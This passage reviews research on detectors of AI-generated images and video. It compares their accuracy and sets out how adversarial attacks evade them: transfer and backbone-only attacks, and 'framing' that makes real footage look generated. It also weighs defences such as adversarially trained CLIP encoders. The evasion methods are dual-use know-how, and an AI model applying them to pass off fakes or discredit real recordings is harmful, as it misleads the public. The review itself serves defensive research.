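UnivFD is 24 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on the first collection and 10 points more accurate on the second. But on GenImage, the ResNet-50 ranks the pictures slightly better. Its accuracy is lower because its threshold no longer fits. With pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, its average precision is 86.2% but its accuracy is only 57.8%. NPR is the most accurate on ForenSynths, where most of the generators are older, but does badly on GenImage, while the frozen transformers are more consistent.

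Park and colleagues built their own detector, MoLD, which combines features from all 24 layers of CLIP. They used all the layers because the last ones mainly encode what a picture shows, while generators tend to leave local traces. When they trained a separate head on each of eight layers, the middle layers usually did better than the last one.

These results don't show how much the transformer contributes, because CLIP was also trained on far more images than the CNN. The transformer probably helps, since Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that CLIP's transformer version detects generated images better than its ResNet version.

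### New generators, ordinary processing and deliberate attack

Detectors have to handle pictures that websites have compressed or resized, as well as images from unseen generators. Park and colleagues tested MoLD on blurred, compressed and resized pictures, and its average precision stayed high, although it fell as blur and compression increased. They mention that someone could make such changes to avoid detection, but they didn't optimise any change against the detector.

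Even without an attacker, a detector that scores well on one collection of images may not score well on another. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested published detectors on generated images whose file format and compression matched those of the real ones. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. UnivFD scored 0.68 and the 2020 ResNet-50 scored 0.46. After retraining on similar images, the same two designs reached 0.95 and 0.99.

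Eddoubi and colleagues also added random noise with the same maximum change per pixel as their attacks, to compare ordinary disturbance with deliberate attack. The noise lowered the AUC by 10 to 16% of its original value, while the attacks lowered it by 65 to 87%, depending on the budget. As with other classifiers, a detector's tolerance of noise is weak evidence that it can resist an attack.

In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference for video. A frozen CLIP with a linear head flagged 98.9% of the generated clips in a general benchmark, but none after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels.

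They also tested the opposite attack, which they call framing. It alters real footage so that a detector flags it as generated, which could help someone dismiss an authentic recording. With a change of one brightness level, four of the six published detectors they attacked flagged nearly every real political clip.

### From Carlini and Farid to attacks on CLIP

Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2020. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) describes attacks on forensic classifiers, including the ResNet-50 by Wang and colleagues. According to Eddoubi and colleagues, the attacks lowered one classifier's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 in the white-box setting and to 0.22 in the black-box setting. An AUC near zero is much worse than guessing, because the detector scores nearly every generated image as more likely to be real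 than the real images.

Diffusion models have since largely replaced the generators of 2020, and frozen transformers have become common in detectors. The survey *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) noted that the follow-up attacks it covered had not been tried on more modern detectors.

De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* that CLIP-based detectors, like CNN-based ones, were vulnerable to white-box attacks, but that attacks didn't transfer easily between the two kinds. Early studies of ordinary classification had found similar limits on transfer between CNNs and transformers. The finding suggested that an attacker without access to a detector would at least have to guess whether it was based on CLIP or a CNN.

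### RAID: one attack on seven detectors

RAID shows that an attacker doesn't have to know which detector will be used. Eddoubi and colleagues took 4,800 real photographs and used each of four text-to-image models to generate a counterpart from each photograph's caption, which gave 24,000 pictures in all. They then ran PGD on both the real and the generated pictures, maximising the average loss across seven detectors. They used three versions of the attack, each with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, so the published collection has 216,000 attacked pictures.

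Three of the seven detectors use CLIP and four are CNNs. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the seven because the published versions did poorly on the clean pictures. The table gives each detector's AUC at a budget of 16/255. In the last column, the attack used only the other six detectors. The clean figures seem to come from a slightly different selection of pictures.

| Detector | Built on | Clean | White-box attack | Attack on the other six |
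|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (2020), retrained | ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Corvi (2023), retrained | modified ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Cavia (2024), retrained | ResNet-50 on 9×9-pixel patches | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Chen (2024) | ConvNeXt | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Chen (2024) | CLIP | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Koutlis (2024) | CLIP | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ojha (UnivFD), retrained | CLIP | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

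Neither design resists a white-box attack. Attacks computed on a single detector mostly transferred to detectors with the same type of network, as De Rosa and colleagues had found. Attacks computed on one CLIP detector lowered the AUC of the other CLIP detectors by at least 78%, but lowered the AUC of the Wang and Corvi detectors by at most 5.5%. The combined attack worked on both types.

The last column probably overstates how well the combined attack works on an unfamiliar detector, because some of the detectors are closely related. When one CLIP detector was the target, the six still included two others, and Corvi's network is a modification of Wang's. Cavia's network, which judges tiny patches separately, has no such close relative in the group and held up best.

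Eddoubi and colleagues therefore tested nine detectors from outside the group, again at 16/255. The AUCs of four simple heads on other transformers, including two versions of DINOv2, fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75. Of five recently published detectors, three fell to between 0.56 and 0.67. The other two did much worse, with DDA falling from 0.93 to 0.34 and OmniAID from 0.78 to 0.15. All nine became less reliable, but the success of an attacker who knew nothing about the detector would have varied widely from one detector to another.

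The perturbation budgets are also large, and Eddoubi and colleagues don't call the changes imperceptible. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the attacked images average 0.85 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255. Eddoubi and colleagues point out that RAID can show that a detector is weak but not that it is robust.

They also did not design the changes to survive compression, so uploading a picture might undo some of them. For video, Cakiroglu and colleagues found that 74% of the successful evasions of one detector survived re-encoding at default quality. Reducing the clips to 360 pixels, as a platform might, undid more of them.

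Commercial services have the same weakness. Eddoubi and colleagues give the example of a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread in 2023. The service Sightengine rated the picture fake with 70% confidence, but rated it real with 91% confidence after it was altered by an attack computed on Corvi's detector. This is only one picture, but *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) also reports a successful attack on a commercial tool.

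### When the attacker knows only the backbone

A company could build a detector on a public transformer (the backbone) and keep the head it trained secret. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, tested whether this secrecy helps. Their attacker knows the backbone and its weights but not the head, so the attacker trains a substitute head on their own labelled pictures and computes the attack on the backbone and substitute head together. Of the pictures the detector originally classified correctly, the table gives the share it mislabelled after the attack, with a budget of 8/255.

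| What the attack used | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole detector (white-box) | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| The backbone and a substitute head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| The backbone alone | 50% | 51% | 28% |

With CLIP and Swin, hiding the head made almost no difference. A simplified case with linear heads shows why. Suppose the attacker's head has weights $u$, and her changes to the picture move its features a distance $r$ in the direction that lowers her own score fastest. If the hidden head has weights $w$, the real detector's score changes by

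$$\Delta s = -\,r\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between $u$ and $w$. If the two heads are identical, the whole movement counts. At an angle of 60°, half of it does, so she has to move the features twice as far. Only at a right angle does the attack have no effect.

Two heads trained for the same task on the same features are unlikely to have nearly orthogonal weight vectors. Real and generated images differ along certain directions in the feature space, and both heads have to use those directions. Training a new head can't change these directions because the backbone is frozen. The attacker can also compute exact gradients through the backbone, which performs nearly all of the detector's computation.

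The last row of the table fits this explanation. Without a substitute head, the attack only pushed the features away from their original values, without aiming them toward either the real or the generated class, and it succeeded about half as often.

The attack works even when the substitute head isn't a close copy of the hidden one. Against CLIP, it succeeded at least 98% of the time whether the hidden head had one, two or three layers. Its success rate was still 98.5% when the attacker had only 100 real and 100 generated pictures from the detector's training data. The rate fell to 85% when the attacker's training pictures came from other sources, and to 70% when the attacker also didn't know how the developers had augmented their pictures. Using a different head therefore gives a developer hardly any protection, though unusual training data gives some.

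The backbone matters more. Attacks computed on CLIP or Swin fooled a DINOv2 detector only 8 to 10% of the time, whereas attacks between CLIP and Swin succeeded about 56% of the time. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 has smoother gradients and is inherently more stable. But their white-box attack took only 14 steps and still left 38% of the pictures correctly classified. Ordinary networks rarely withstand a perturbation budget of 8/255, so a stronger attack might well remove much of DINOv2's advantage.

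Some detectors have no trained head. They pass the picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and flag it as generated if the copy is very close to the original. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that small changes to a generated picture can increase the difference between it and its copy, so that it passes as real. The attacks transferred between detectors because the detectors all rely on this difference, and detection remained much worse even after the attacked pictures underwent further real-world degradation.

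### Statistical features

One proposed remedy adds evidence that an attacker supposedly doesn't control. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, keep a frozen CLIP but change its inputs and add to its features in three ways:

- They cut the picture into patches, then shuffle and rotate these, so that the detector can't rely on what the picture shows.
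- They extract the noise that a denoising network would remove.
- They compute four statistics of the combined features after a frequency transform: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are).

They argue that attacks mostly alter simple statistics and visible content, and leave the kurtosis largely unchanged. These additions raised the accuracy of the best recent detector they tested from 81.9% to 97.15% on attacked images.

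The attacked pictures came from an earlier study by Abdullah and colleagues, who had altered a generator so that its output fooled other models. The attack was not adaptive, because nobody had optimised the pictures against the new features. The improved detector's training set also included unattacked pictures from that study, while the 81.9% is for the original detector as published. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on pictures more like the test pictures.

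Shahjahan and colleagues left RAID out of their tests because its noise lowers image quality. They found that RAID scored more than three times worse than the images they used on a measure of how far a set of images differs from real ones. This is a fair objection to RAID's larger perturbation budgets, but it doesn't show how well their detector handles faint changes.

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this with white-box attacks on a version trained for video. On one general benchmark, that version flagged every generated clip before the attack and none after changes of 2 brightness levels. An attacker who can compute gradients through the kurtosis can also change it.

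### Adversarially trained detectors

Adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked images, is the obvious alternative, but the evidence on it conflicts. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) tried several forms of it and found that detectors ended at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The same training worked for distinguishing two kinds of object. The study explains the failure by arguing that adversarial training reduces the information a detector's features carry about the label. This is plausible because a generator's traces can be as faint as an attack, so a network that learns to ignore faint changes may also lose the traces.

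*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) reports that adversarially trained detectors were about as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones in two datasets, CelebA and SDFace. Ordinary ResNets and ViTs were nearly 100% accurate on the clean images, so these fakes may have been easy to recognise. A stronger attack might also lower the adversarially trained detectors' accuracy.

The way training started may also have caused the failures, as it did with DeiT-S on ImageNet. Cakiroglu and colleagues started from a CLIP encoder already trained to resist attacks, and fine-tuned only its last four blocks and the head on attacked real and generated clips. Training didn't collapse, and the resulting detectors withstood adaptive attacks on most of the clips they had flagged.

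### Hardened CLIP encoders

The simplest way to use such an encoder is to freeze it and train a new head on top, as Mavali and colleagues proposed. They found that this improved robustness but described it as a partial remedy. Cakiroglu and colleagues later attacked this detector with full knowledge of it, using PGD, APGD and Square Attack.

Cakiroglu and colleagues' benchmark consists of generated clips of invented politicians and real political footage. The detectors were trained on a general collection of videos, and the detection threshold is set so that at most 5% of the real clips are wrongly flagged as generated. R2 and R4 are CLIP encoders adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 2 and 4 brightness levels. Δ-CLIP is a larger CLIP encoder adversarially trained on far more data, and Tau-Anchor is their fine-tuned version of it.

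| Detector | Generated clips flagged, no attack | At 1 level | At 2 levels | At 4 levels | Real clips flagged after framing at 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP with linear head | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shahjahan and colleagues | 23.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 97.1% |
| Mavali and colleagues, R2 | 38.1% | 23.6% | 16.4% | 13.5% | 53.6% |
| Mavali and colleagues, R4 | 39.4% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 23.9% | 30.4% |
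| Mavali and colleagues, Δ-CLIP | 18.2% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 14.1% |

With R4, the detector keeps nearly three quarters of its correct detections after changes of 2 levels, while the ordinary CLIP loses all of its own. The R4 detector's main weakness is that it misses six in ten generated clips even without an attack. It does much better when the test clips are more like the training clips. On another benchmark, the Δ-CLIP version flagged 94% of the generated clips before the attack and 87% after changes of 4 levels.

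The hardened encoders help because they limit how far an attack can move the features, a distance Cakiroglu and colleagues call the attack's reach. A clip keeps its label as long as its distance from the threshold is greater than the reach. STREAM, an ordinary detector, fails on half of the generated clips at changes below 0.08 levels, less than the smallest step a video file can record. Detectors built on Δ-CLIP fail on half of the clips only at changes of 5 to 8 levels. With a hardened encoder, knowing the backbone helps an attacker much less, because even the best change within the budget moves the features only a little.

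Tau-Anchor adds adversarial fine-tuning and a loss term that pushes generated clips further above the threshold. The fine-tuning matters more than the loss term. With Mądry and colleagues' standard objective in place of the new loss, the same encoder still flagged 69.1% of the generated clips at 2 levels and 55.1% at 4 levels, compared with 69.2% and 59.3% for Tau-Anchor on the same subset.

The attacks on Tau-Anchor were adaptive and reasonably thorough. On a general benchmark, extending PGD from 100 to 1,000 steps found no new evasions at 4 levels. But Tau-Anchor's own developers ran these tests, on 225 generated and 185 real political clips. The largest budget in the table is also only half of RAID's smallest. Finally, the tests used video, where the detector averages features over 11 frames, so its accuracy on single images could differ.
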